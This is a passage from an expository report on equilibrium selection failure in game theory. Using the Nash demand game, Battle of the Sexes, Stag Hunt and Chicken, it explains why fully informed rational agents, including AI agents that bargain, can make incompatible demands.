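# Equilibrium selection failure among fully informed rational agents

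## Games with several equilibria and the terms needed to discuss them

In game theory, an equilibrium selection failure occurs when players miss an equilibrium (a stable combination of choices) that would have been better for all of them, because nothing determined which equilibrium they would play. For example, two negotiators have 100 units to divide. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's, and if the demands add up to more than 100, neither gets anything. Both know the rules and what the units are worth to the other, and both reason without error. Each demands 60, expecting the other to settle for 40, and both get nothing. Both would have done better with an even split or a 60–40 split in either direction.

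Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, idealised bargainers in much this way. He assumed two highly rational individuals of equal bargaining skill, each able to compare their own desires accurately and each with full knowledge of the other's tastes and preferences. None of these assumptions concerns what each bargainer expects the other to demand, and the two negotiators fail because of those expectations.

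### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player from every combination of strategies. A strategy is something the player could choose to do, such as "demand 60"; in a game with several moves, it is a full plan for all of them. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes an outcome, which need not match the money the player receives. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, illustrates the difference with a British television show in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that one takes $100,000, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never leaves Sarah with less money, but if she likes the even split best and would rather see Steven win than nobody, she does better by splitting,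 whatever Steven picks. We therefore need to know the contestants' preferences as well as the prizes to define the game. When two players with known payoffs end up with nothing, an unmentioned taste for fairness or spite cannot explain it, since the payoffs already include such tastes.

The game Battle of the Sexes helps define the other terms. Its two players want to choose the same activity, but each prefers a different one. In the traditional story, they are a couple planning an evening out. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

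| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used these payoffs to test how AI language models play.

A player's conjecture is a probability distribution over what the other players will do, and a best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff under that conjecture. If Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will choose A with probability p, Player 1's expected payoff is 10p from A and 7(1 − p) from B, so A is the best response whenever p is above 7/17, or about 41%. Player 2 prefers B, so A is Player 2's best response only when Player 2 thinks the probability that Player 1 will choose A is above 10/17, or about 59%. The payoffs determine these thresholds but not the players' conjectures.

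A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined the concept and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, both players choosing A is an equilibrium because a player who switched to B alone would get 0. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for the same reason. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* breaks the definition into two conditions: each player's action is optimal given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. A player can meet the first condition by careful reasoning alone, but the second also depends on the other player.

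Nash saw that having several equilibria could be a problem. In the 1951 paper, he called a game solvable only if its equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, meaning that each player can take their strategy from any equilibrium and the combination is still an equilibrium. Two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, always meet this condition. Battle of the Sexes does not, because both players get 0 if Player 1 plays their part of the A equilibrium and Player 2 plays theirs of the B equilibrium. One of Nash's own examples also has two equilibria that the players rank in opposite order. He labelled it "unsolvable" and added that empirical tests showed a tendency toward one of the two.

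An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other available outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Both equilibria just described are efficient, and the outcomes in which each player gets 0 are not. Miscoordination means that each player's choice belongs to some efficient equilibrium but the choices together do not form one.

Players can also randomise. A pure strategy picks one action for certain, whereas a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium has both players showing heads with probability 1/2. Battle of the Sexes has a mixed equilibrium in addition to its two pure ones. Player 1 chooses A with probability 10/17 and Player 2 chooses A with probability 7/17. These probabilities leave each player indifferent between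 A and B, so neither can gain by changing strategy. The players match with probability 140/289, about 48%, and each expects a payoff of roughly 4.1, compared with at least 7 in either pure equilibrium. Game theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), it may be a real act of randomising, or it may represent the other players' uncertainty about a choice that the player makes without randomising.

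### Stag Hunt and Chicken

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunters choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because both hunters are better off in it. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in this game means that hare is the best response for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. Hare is then worth 2.5 on average and stag only 2. Stag becomes the better choice once the hunter is more than two-thirds confident that the other will also choose it. A second version in the same language-model tests pays each hunter 5 if both choose stag and 3 if both choose hare, and it pays 4 to a hunter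 who chooses hare while the other chooses stag. The joint stag hunt pays more in this version, but the confidence needed to choose stag rises to three-quarters.

Two hunters who both hunt hare are in an equilibrium, so they have not miscoordinated. This may still be an equilibrium selection failure, because both would have done better in the equilibrium where both hunt stag.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Only each driver's ranking of the outcomes matters, so the table gives ranks instead of payoffs, again with Player 1's first.

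| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | second-best, second-best | third-best, best |
| Player 1 goes straight | best, third-best | worst, worst |

Chicken has two pure equilibria, and in each, exactly one driver swerves. If both go straight, each has played their part of the equilibrium they preferred, but both would have been better off in either equilibrium. If both swerve, their choices also fail to form an equilibrium, but this is not a selection failure, because no equilibrium would have been better for both drivers.

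### The Nash demand game

The two negotiators at the start were playing the Nash demand game. Nash developed it as a model of negotiation in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, first a RAND Corporation paper (Nash, 1950) and then a journal article with the same title (Nash, 1953). Suppose the sum to be divided is 100 units. Player 1 demands x and Player 2 demands y at the same time. If x + y is at most 100, each player receives what they demanded. Otherwise, each receives the disagreement payoff, which is what a player gets when there is no agreement and is zero here.

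Every exact division of the sum is an equilibrium. Suppose Player 1 demands 70 and Player 2 demands 30. If Player 2 demanded more, the total would exceed 100 and Player 2 would get nothing. Demanding less would only reduce Player 2's share. The same reasoning applies to Player 1, and to any other exact division, such as 50–50 or 99–1. If the players must name whole numbers, there are 101 such equilibria, and if they may name fractions, there are infinitely many. All of them are efficient. There is also an inefficient equilibrium in which both players demand all 100 and get nothing. Neither can do better by changing only their own demand, because the other's demand leaves nothing to claim.

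Demands of 60 and 60 are not an equilibrium, since the best response to 60 is 40. But each player's demand of 60 is part of an equilibrium in which the other demands 40, so this is miscoordination in the sense defined above. Even a small excess wastes the whole sum, so demands of 51 and 50 have the same result as demands of 90 and 90.

If we allow only demands of 40 and 60, the game is close to Chicken, with a demand of 60 corresponding to going straight. One difference is that a player who demands 40 receives 40 whatever the other player does, while a driver who swerves would prefer the other driver to swerve too.

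All of these games are non-cooperative, a technical term that does not mean the players are hostile. In Bonanno's account, the players of a non-cooperative game either cannot communicate or can communicate but cannot sign binding contracts. Our negotiators cannot communicate before they write their demands.

### What fully informed players know

The negotiators are fully informed in the sense that the rules are common knowledge among them, which requires more than each of them knowing the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. The lateness is mutual knowledge because everyone knows it, but each student may think that nobody else does. If a student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone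 knows it, and so on without end.

The extra levels can change what people do. Two diners have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is messy. The cook announces this fact, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce and, knowing that someone was messy, would have wiped at the first ring. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. Both already knew what the cook announced, but the announcement made it common knowledge, which they needed to work out that their own faces were messy.

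A game has complete information when every player knows the available actions and everyone's payoffs, and this is common knowledge. A "fully informed" player here has complete information but does not necessarily know what the other player will choose. Uncertainty about that choice is called strategic uncertainty. The entry on epistemic foundations distinguishes it from uncertainty about the structure of the game, such as who is playing or what the payoffs are. In the demand game, a player can be certain of the structure and still very uncertain about what the other player will choose.

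The common prior assumption is often made alongside complete information but is separate from it. It holds that players' beliefs differ only because their information differs, so any two players who had seen the same evidence would assign the same probabilities. Formally, there is a single prior distribution from which every player's beliefs follow by updating on what that player has learned (Lipman 2003, *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*). Lipman gives an example that violates this assumption. Player 1 owns an asset worth either 1 or 2. Neither player has any private information about it, but Player 1 gives the low value a probability of 2/3 and Player 2 gives it 1/3. The asset's expected value is then 4/3 to Player 1 and 5/3 to Player 2, so both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2, and this is common knowledge between them. That could not happen between risk-neutral players with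 a common prior.

Lipman says that virtually all of game theory and information economics uses the common prior assumption. Wide use does not by itself justify the assumption. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists readily accept personal utilities but have been unwilling, in practice, to work with personal probabilities.

### Pure coordination and bargaining

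In a pure coordination game, the players do not care which equilibrium they reach, as long as they reach one. The usual example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. The economist Thomas Schelling gave another, in which a couple get separated in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. Any floor will do if both go there, but it makes sense for each to go to a particular floor only if the other is likely to go there too, so each has to guess what the other will guess. Couples often find each other anyway because some spot stands out to both of them. Schelling called such a spot a focal point.

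In bargaining, the players care which equilibrium they reach. Each would rather have an agreement than none, but they rank the possible agreements differently, and a choice that makes agreement more likely may also give the other player the better share. Battle of the Sexes, Chicken and the demand game have this feature. Stag Hunt fits neither category, because the hunters care which equilibrium they reach but agree on which is best.

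*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several AI agents can fail, largely reserves "miscoordination" for agents with the same goals and puts failures between agents with differing goals under "conflict". This report uses "miscoordination" for both. The survey includes a small experiment on the same-goal case. Its researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The training made a clash almost certain, so the result is little evidence of how often such failures would arise on their own, but it shows how two policies can fail together even though each works among agents that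 share it.

According to the survey, it is reasonable to expect that failures between agents with the same goals will tend to diminish as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. The survey does not extend that expectation to agents with different goals, such as the two negotiators. Each negotiator wrongly believed that the other would settle for 40. Was their failure therefore only misperception, meaning a mistaken or poorly supported belief about the counterpart? Would more capable negotiators, whether people or machines, have avoided it?

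## How two fully informed rational players make incompatible demands

The two negotiators can both end up with nothing even if neither is sure that the other will settle for 40. Suppose each thinks that the other will demand 40 with probability 0.8 and 60 with probability 0.2. The table shows what several demands are worth to a negotiator with this conjecture.

| Own demand | Payoff if the other demands 40 | Payoff if the other demands 60 | Expected payoff |
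|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No demand does better than 60. A demand of 40 or less succeeds whether the other negotiator demands 40 or 60, so 40 is the best safe demand. Demands from 41 to 60 succeed only if the other negotiator demands 40, so 60 is better than a compromise such as 50, which carries the same risk for a smaller gain. If p is the probability that the other negotiator demands 40, demanding 60 has an expected value of 60p, which is more than 40 when p is above 2/3. Both negotiators put p at 0.8, so both demand 60. The demands add up to 120, and neither negotiator gets anything.

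Each negotiator accepted a one-in-five chance of getting nothing because the average payoff was better. This wasn't reckless, since the payoffs already reflect how much each negotiator dislikes risk. Neither of them miscalculated or overlooked a rule, but this leaves open whether it was a mistake to put the probability at 0.8.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic foundations, holds that decisions involving other people do not require a special kind of rationality. On this view, other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, like chance events and natural disasters, and their payoffs matter only as evidence of what they will do. But that evidence may be informative here, since our negotiators know each other's payoffs and it is common knowledge that both are rational. This raises the question of whether they could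 have reasoned their way to better conjectures.

### Which demands are rationalizable

A rational player chooses a best response to some conjecture about what the other player will do. A player who knows the other is rational therefore expects the other to make only such choices. If rationality is common knowledge, the same restriction applies to what each player expects the other to expect, and so on at every level.

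Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how much this excludes. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, give a two-player definition of rationalizability. A strategy is justifiable if it is optimal under some belief about what the other player will do. It is rationalizable if the player can justify it with a belief that gives positive probability only to strategies the other player can justify under the same restriction, and so on without end.

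A game's rationalizable strategies are those that remain after repeatedly deleting every strategy that is not a best response to any conjecture about the other players' remaining strategies. Each round may delete strategies that were best responses only to conjectures about strategies already deleted, and the process ends when a round removes nothing. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) present a theorem in *Epistemic Game Theory* showing that, if nothing else restricts the players' beliefs, the surviving strategies are exactly the ones that players might choose when all are rational, all believe that the others are rational, all believe that the others believe this, and so on.

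In a game that Bernheim constructed, players A and B have four strategies each. B's fourth strategy is never a best response, so a rational B won't play it. A's fourth is a best response only if B might play B's fourth, so a rational A who knows that B is rational won't play it either. Common knowledge of rationality rules out no other strategies. The only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing their second strategies, but their first and third strategies also survive, because they form a cycle in which each is a best response to another. Bernheim adds that if both players used only their first and third strategies and outguessed each other equally often, they would average a payoff of 3.5 each, compared with 3 in the equilibrium. So common knowledge of rationality need not lead players to an equilibrium, even when there is only one.

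In the demand game, the procedure removes nothing. Player 1 can reason, "I demand 60 because I expect you to demand 40. You would demand 40 because you expect me to demand 60. You would expect that because you think I expect you to demand 40." This reasoning can repeat forever, and at every step each player's demand is the best response to what they expect. Player 2 can reason the same way with the roles reversed and also demand 60. Each player's reasoning is internally consistent but conflicts with the other's, which they cannot see.

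The same kind of chain works for any two positive demands that add up to 100, not just 60 and 40, because each is a best response to the other. A demand of 100 is the best response to a player who demands nothing. Demanding nothing is a best response only for a player who is certain that the other will demand 100, because every demand then yields zero. Every demand from 0 to 100 is therefore rationalizable.

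Rationalizability does allow some silly choices. Bernheim describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1. But 7 is a best response to 8, 8 is a best response to 9, and so on, so every positive integer is rationalizable. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) discusses stricter tests that also delete weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. This deletion leaves only 1 in Machina's game. In the negotiators' demand game, it removes 0 and then 100, but leaves the other 99 demands in place.

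### Bold and timid negotiators

For simplicity, the chain assumed that expectations were certain, but the 0.8 and 0.2 conjecture is just as compatible with common knowledge of rationality. Call a negotiator bold if they hold this conjecture and demand 60. A timid negotiator holds the opposite conjecture, giving probability 0.8 to a demand of 60 and 0.2 to a demand of 40. They do best by demanding 40, since demanding 60 has an expected payoff of only 12. Suppose bold negotiators believe with probability 0.8 that the other is timid, and timid negotiators believe with probability 0.8 that the other is bold. Both types maximise their expected payoff, so nobody has reason to doubt anyone's rationality at any level. But two bold negotiators can still meet, and both will then demand 60.

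Two players can make incompatible demands even if they have a common prior. For example, a mediator might pick a pair of demands at random, using the probabilities below, and tell each player only their own demand.

| | Player 2 hears 40 | Player 2 hears 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hears 40 | 10% | 40% |
| Player 1 hears 60 | 40% | 10% |

A negotiator who hears 60 knows there is an 80% chance that the other heard 40. This is our original conjecture, and the best response is to demand 60. A negotiator who hears 40 thinks there is an 80% chance that the other heard 60, and does best by demanding 40. Since neither can gain by ignoring what they heard, this is a correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which players' choices may depend on related signals. The negotiators agree about all the odds and differ only in what they heard, yet one time in ten they both demand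 60 and get nothing.

Players' private experiences could replace the mediator. Hillas and Kohlberg describe the game theorist Robert Aumann's view that players are bound to have all sorts of information unrelated to the payoffs, and that writing all of it into the game would be impractical. For example, one negotiator might have a private experience that leads her to expect concessions, and that experience might be correlated with a different one on the other side.

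### What the negotiators would have to know

Common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality does not guarantee an equilibrium, even with a common prior. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for the weakest conditions that do. They first observed that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This is nearly true by definition, since each player is then making a best response to what the others actually do. The players need no common knowledge, and they do not need to know that the others are rational.

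One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples also shows how limited this observation is. Two players, Rowena and Colin, get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing if their choices differ. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a situation in which each player knows that the other will choose D, and so chooses D. Rowena also thinks there is an even chance that Colin is irrational. This is an equilibrium, but both would have done better in the one where they choose C. Knowing each other's choices kept them from miscoordinating but did not prevent an equilibrium selection failure.

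Our negotiators write their demands in secret, so neither knows what the other will choose. Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A applies to two players in this position. If both players know both payoff functions, each knows that the other is rational, and each knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. To "know" something here means to give it probability 1. Mutual knowledge is enough, so neither player needs to know that the other knows these things.

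Player 2 knows Player 1's payoffs and conjecture and knows that Player 1 is rational, so Player 2's conjecture gives positive probability only to choices that are best responses to Player 1's conjecture. The same argument works with the players swapped. If we treat Player 2's conjecture as a mixed strategy for Player 1, and Player 1's conjecture as a mixed strategy for Player 2, then each strategy gives positive probability only to best responses to the other. The two conjectures therefore form a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

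The proof requires each player to know the other's conjecture, and this condition is missing when both demand 60. Both players know the payoffs and know that the other is rational. If Player 1 also knew that Player 2 held the 0.8 and 0.2 conjecture, Player 1 would repeat the calculation at the start and conclude that Player 2 was certain to demand 60. Player 1 could not then give a probability of 0.8 to a demand of 40. So Player 1 does not know Player 2's conjecture, and the same reasoning applies to Player 2. The players cannot deduce each other's conjectures from the payoffs and their rationality, because these are compatible with conjectures that lead to any demand from 1 to 99.

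If only Player 1 learned what Player 2 expected, Player 1 would demand 40, Player 2 would demand 60, and they would divide the full amount. If both players learn that the other holds the 0.8 and 0.2 conjecture, and each assumes that this has not changed, each expects a demand of 60 and demands 40, which leaves 20 units unclaimed. Theorem A does not apply, because each player knows what the other used to expect rather than what the other expects now. To meet its conditions, the players need conjectures that they would still hold after learning each other's.

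Aumann and Brandenburger use the example of a customer buying a car to show how one player could know another's conjecture. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and the customer knows these statistics, so she knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger do not want to make too much of this story. It depends on a large population of similar bargainers with a record of past behaviour. Two negotiators who meet once, with no such record, would have to learn each other's conjectures in some other way.

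Even mutual knowledge of conjectures would not rule out every clash. Suppose each negotiator believes the other will demand 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3, and each knows the other's conjecture. Demanding 40 yields a certain 40, and demanding 60 yields 60 with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 40. Every other demand has a lower expected payoff. These conjectures form a Nash equilibrium and meet all the conditions of Theorem A. But each negotiator is indifferent between 40 and 60, so both may demand 60 without being irrational or misjudging the other's beliefs. If their demands followed these probabilities independently, the negotiators would get nothing in one game out of nine and leave 20 units unclaimed in four out of nine.

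Dekel and Siniscalchi stress this limitation. Under such conditions, the players' beliefs about each other form an equilibrium, but their choices may not. The players cannot make incompatible demands if each is certain what the other will demand and these beliefs are mutually known. For example, if Player 1 is sure that Player 2 will demand 40 and Player 2 is sure that Player 1 will demand 60, each has only one best response. But this assumes that the negotiators already know how they will divide the 100 units.

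### Three or more players

With more than two players, equilibrium also requires any two players to agree about what a third will do. Bernheim points out that in a three-person game with two equilibria, a player may think that one opponent anticipates the first equilibrium and the other anticipates the second. Suppose three people are dividing 100 units and have two divisions in mind, 50–25–25 and 20–40–40. If Player 1 expects Player 2 to demand 25, as in the first division, and Player 3 to demand 40, as in the second, Player 1's best response is to demand 35, which is not Player 1's share in either division.

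For games like this, Aumann and Brandenburger proved Theorem B, which has stronger conditions than Theorem A. The players must have a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, but the payoffs and the players' rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. Under these conditions, everyone with a conjecture about a given player has the same one, and the shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

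The common prior is necessary even if the players already agree about what each individual will do. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between two bets. The risky bet pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ, and the safe bet pays 2 either way. Everyone thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. If the coins were independent, they would match half the time, so the risky bet would be worth 1.5 and Matt should take the safe one. But Matt puts the probability of a match at 3/4, which makes the risky bet worth 2.25. These conjectures can be common knowledge, along with the payoffs and everyone's rationality, even though Matt's risky bet is not part of the game's only Nash equilibrium.

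Even with a common prior, the players need common knowledge of their conjectures. In another version of the example, they have a common prior and know each other's conjectures, but the conjectures are not common knowledge, and Matt again takes the risky bet. Aumann and Brandenburger note that adding any finite number of further levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" does not help.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. As Aumann and Brandenburger point out, players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. Two negotiators who each guess that the other will demand 50 will divide the sum evenly, even if neither knows what the other is thinking.

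### Is the equilibrium self-evident?

One might object that rational players would not hold clashing conjectures, because they would see what the equilibrium was and expect each other to play it. Nash made an argument of this kind in 1950, which van Damme quotes in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002). Nash assumed that a rational prediction of play should be unique, that the players should be able to work it out and use it, and that knowing it should not give any of them a reason to act differently. Only a Nash equilibrium meets all three requirements, because if the prediction were anything else, some player who knew it would do better by departing from it.

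The argument is sound if there is a unique prediction, but we have no reason yet to think the demand game has one. Van Damme calls the existence of several equilibria a serious problem for this defence of Nash equilibrium. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, one starts by supposing that there is an established way to play the game, then asks what it must be like for rational players to go along with it. They trace one version of this idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who imagined players taking advice from game theorists, all of whom give the same advice. If our negotiators had advisers who favoured different equilibria, each might hear "demand 60, since the other side will take 40".

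Hillas and Kohlberg also give an example in which equilibrium analysis leaves the players' expectations open.

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses T | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

There are three equilibrium outcomes, with payoffs of 8 and 5, 7 and 6, or 6 and 3. In the last of these, Player 2 chooses R because they are unsure what Player 1 will do. Equilibrium is therefore consistent with Player 1 being certain that Player 2 will choose L, being certain of C, or being certain of R. Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that equilibrium analysis does not show which of these Player 1 would believe. If Player 1 expects their favourite equilibrium and chooses T, while Player 2 expects theirs and chooses C, both get nothing.

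A defender of the objection might reply that the players have the same information about the game and so should form the same assessment of how people will play it. The economist John Harsanyi was the first to argue this, according to Hillas and Kohlberg, and Aumann named it the Harsanyi doctrine. If the players also knew that they shared an assessment and knew what it was, they would meet the conditions of Theorem A. But any exact division of the 100 units could be the one they both expect. To apply the doctrine, each player has to know which assessment rational people form, and the shared information about the payoffs does not include this.

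The symmetry between the negotiators does not by itself give either of them a reason to demand 50. If they are in identical positions and reason identically, they will make the same demand, and 50 is the most that both can demand without clashing. But neither can raise or lower the other's demand by changing their own, so demanding 50 is a good idea only for someone who already thinks the other is likely to demand 50. Dekel and Gul make a similar point in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Some people have argued that each player should cooperate because identical reasoners will do the same thing. Dekel and Gul respond that a player who considers departing from the expected outcome cannot assume that the other will depart with them.

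The argument from symmetry is better in the demand game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because two demands of 50 at least form an equilibrium. But symmetry does not single out this equilibrium. The conjectures that gave probability 2/3 to a demand of 40 were also symmetric, and they allowed both players to demand 60. In Battle of the Sexes, identical reasoning can hurt the players. They end up apart if both choose the activity they like best or if both give way. The only equilibrium in which they reason alike is the mixed one, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium.

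Players who agreed on an equilibrium beforehand would have matching expectations, and Bernheim thinks they would probably stick to it. But Bernheim notes that the discussion in which they reach the agreement is presumably a game as well, so this defence may beg the question. The claim that the equilibrium is self-evident has the same weakness, because it is meant to explain why rational players' expectations match but assumes that they all see the same equilibrium as obvious. Bernheim regards this assumption as a psychological hypothesis that may be true of some people in some games, not as a consequence of rationality.

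Dekel and Siniscalchi similarly take the formal results to suggest that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium behaviour. Dekel and Gul are also dissatisfied with attempts to justify Nash equilibrium by what players know, partly because some of these attempts rely on the common prior assumption. Unless a theory of rationality can pick out one equilibrium for everybody, our negotiators can still make incompatible demands despite the objection.

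### Subjective equilibrium

If rationality does not guarantee that players' beliefs are correct, we need an equilibrium concept that allows for mistaken beliefs. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's choice maximises their expected payoff given their own beliefs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses this concept for games in which each player submits a program to act on their behalf. Incompatible programs can waste the gains in these games, just as incompatible demands do. Results that hold for subjective equilibria are more general than results that hold only for Nash equilibria, because they do not depend on the players predicting each other correctly.

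The two demands of 60, together with the two 0.8 and 0.2 conjectures, are a subjective equilibrium. Either negotiator would regret their demand as soon as they saw the other's, so the demands are not a Nash equilibrium, and "equilibrium" is perhaps a misleading word.

Subjective equilibrium is also less demanding than rationalizability, because it requires players to be rational but not to expect the others to be. In Bernheim's game with four strategies, A could choose the fourth in a subjective equilibrium by expecting B to do the same, even though no belief would make that choice rational for B. Common knowledge of rationality rules out this expectation. In the demand game it rules out no demand, because every demand is a best response to something that a rational negotiator might demand. Two rational, fully informed negotiators could therefore each demand 99, each certain that the other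 would ask for 1, and both get nothing.

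## Whether strategic uncertainty is a kind of misperception

Some people who write about advanced AI hold that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. They would work out how the war was likely to end, divide the disputed resources accordingly, and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. If this is right, two negotiators who both demand 60 must have got something wrong, even if we cannot say what. The argument has four premises:

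- If a conflict is costly, some deal exists that every party would prefer to it.
- Well-informed agents know that such a deal exists.
- Agents who know this will reach such a deal.
- Ideal agents are well informed.

It follows that agents fight only if they are less than ideal, for example because they misperceive their situation. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni replies to several arguments for expecting smart AI systems to avoid catastrophic conflict. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but finds these arguments unconvincing and overconfident.

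### Why a deal that everyone prefers may not be reached

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) defends the first premise. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it otherwise, and the war costs them c(A) and c(B) respectively. For risk-neutral states, war is worth p − c(A) to A and 1 − p − c(B) to B. A prefers peace if its share is above p − c(A), and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + c(B). Both costs are positive, so there are always shares that satisfy both states. Fearon calls these shares the bargaining range.

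In Fearon's example, the prize is $100, each state has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each state $20. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. This holds only if the prize can be divided and neither state enjoys gambling over it. The states do not have to agree on the odds. Fearon points out that rational states know there is only one true probability of victory, so they know that some deal is better for both, whatever it is.

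This supports the first two premises but not the third. There are 39 whole-dollar splits in the range, and a state can know all of them without knowing which one the other state will hold out for. Suppose the states name their shares simultaneously and fight if the shares add up to more than $100. This is the Nash demand game with a disagreement payoff of 30 instead of 0. If A thinks that B will demand 40 with probability q and 60 otherwise, demanding 60 is worth 60q + 30(1 − q) to A. That is more than the 40 A can get safely by demanding 40 whenever q is above 1/3. In the original game, q had to be above 2/3. A bold demand requires less confidence here because each side has less to lose from conflict.

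Dividing the prize by each side's odds of winning the war would solve the problem if both states used that rule, but other rules are also sensible. Keep the even odds and the $100 prize, and suppose that war would cost A $10 and B $30. War is then worth $40 to A and $20 to B. Dividing by the odds gives each state $50. The states could instead share the gains from peace equally. Peace saves $40 in total, so each would get $20 more than it expects from war, which gives A $60 and B $40. Both divisions are in the bargaining range, and the states can agree on all the facts used to calculate them. But if A demands its share under equal gains and B demands its share under the odds, the demands add up to $110, which is more than the prize, and the states fight.

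A defender of the argument could say that ideal agents would know what the other side was going to demand. This changes the meaning of "well informed" from having complete information to also knowing the other side's choice. Agents with complete information can know that good deals exist and still fail to reach one. Agents who also know each other's choices will reach a deal, but the argument then assumes that ideal agents can predict each other, which needs its own defence. A defender could also say that real negotiators talk first. That may help, but the talk is itself part of a larger game, as Bernheim observed about agreements made before play.

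### Three senses of "mistaken"

A more modest version of the claim is that rational agents can clash, but only because at least one of them is mistaken about the other. To assess this, we need to separate three meanings of "mistaken".

A belief may turn out to be false. It may be unsupported by the believer's evidence. Or it may be correctable by facts about the game, which means that the believer would give it up on learning more about the available actions, the payoffs or the other player's rationality. A belief can have one of these faults without having the others. A traveller who trusts a misprinted timetable has a well-supported belief that is false, and someone who is certain of winning a lottery has an unsupported belief even if the ticket wins.

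Most of the literature on failed bargaining is about mistakes that players would correct if they knew the facts of the game. In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen describe models in which a player refuses to back down because he misjudges the other player's payoffs and expects that player to accept. In Fearon's starker example, both states in the $100 dispute are sure of winning, so each values war at $80, and no division can give both of them that much. At least one state is wrong about its military prospects, and this error hides the bargaining range, whereas our negotiators can see the whole range.

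Fully informed players have no beliefs that further facts about the game would correct. They can still be uncertain about each other's choices, although the usual models of incomplete information can suggest otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these models conventionally assume that players' beliefs about payoffs settle their beliefs about everything else. A player who learns the others' payoffs is then also certain, and correct, about which rational choices they might make. Under this convention, strategic uncertainty is always uncertainty about payoffs. The mathematics does not require the convention, but Harsanyi, who introduced the models, followed it, and so did later researchers.

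Whether players who clash must hold false or unsupported beliefs depends on the case. In each of the three cases that follow, both players can end up demanding 60.

### Both players are certain that the other will yield

Suppose each negotiator is certain that the other will demand 40. Both demand 60, and both beliefs are false in the event.

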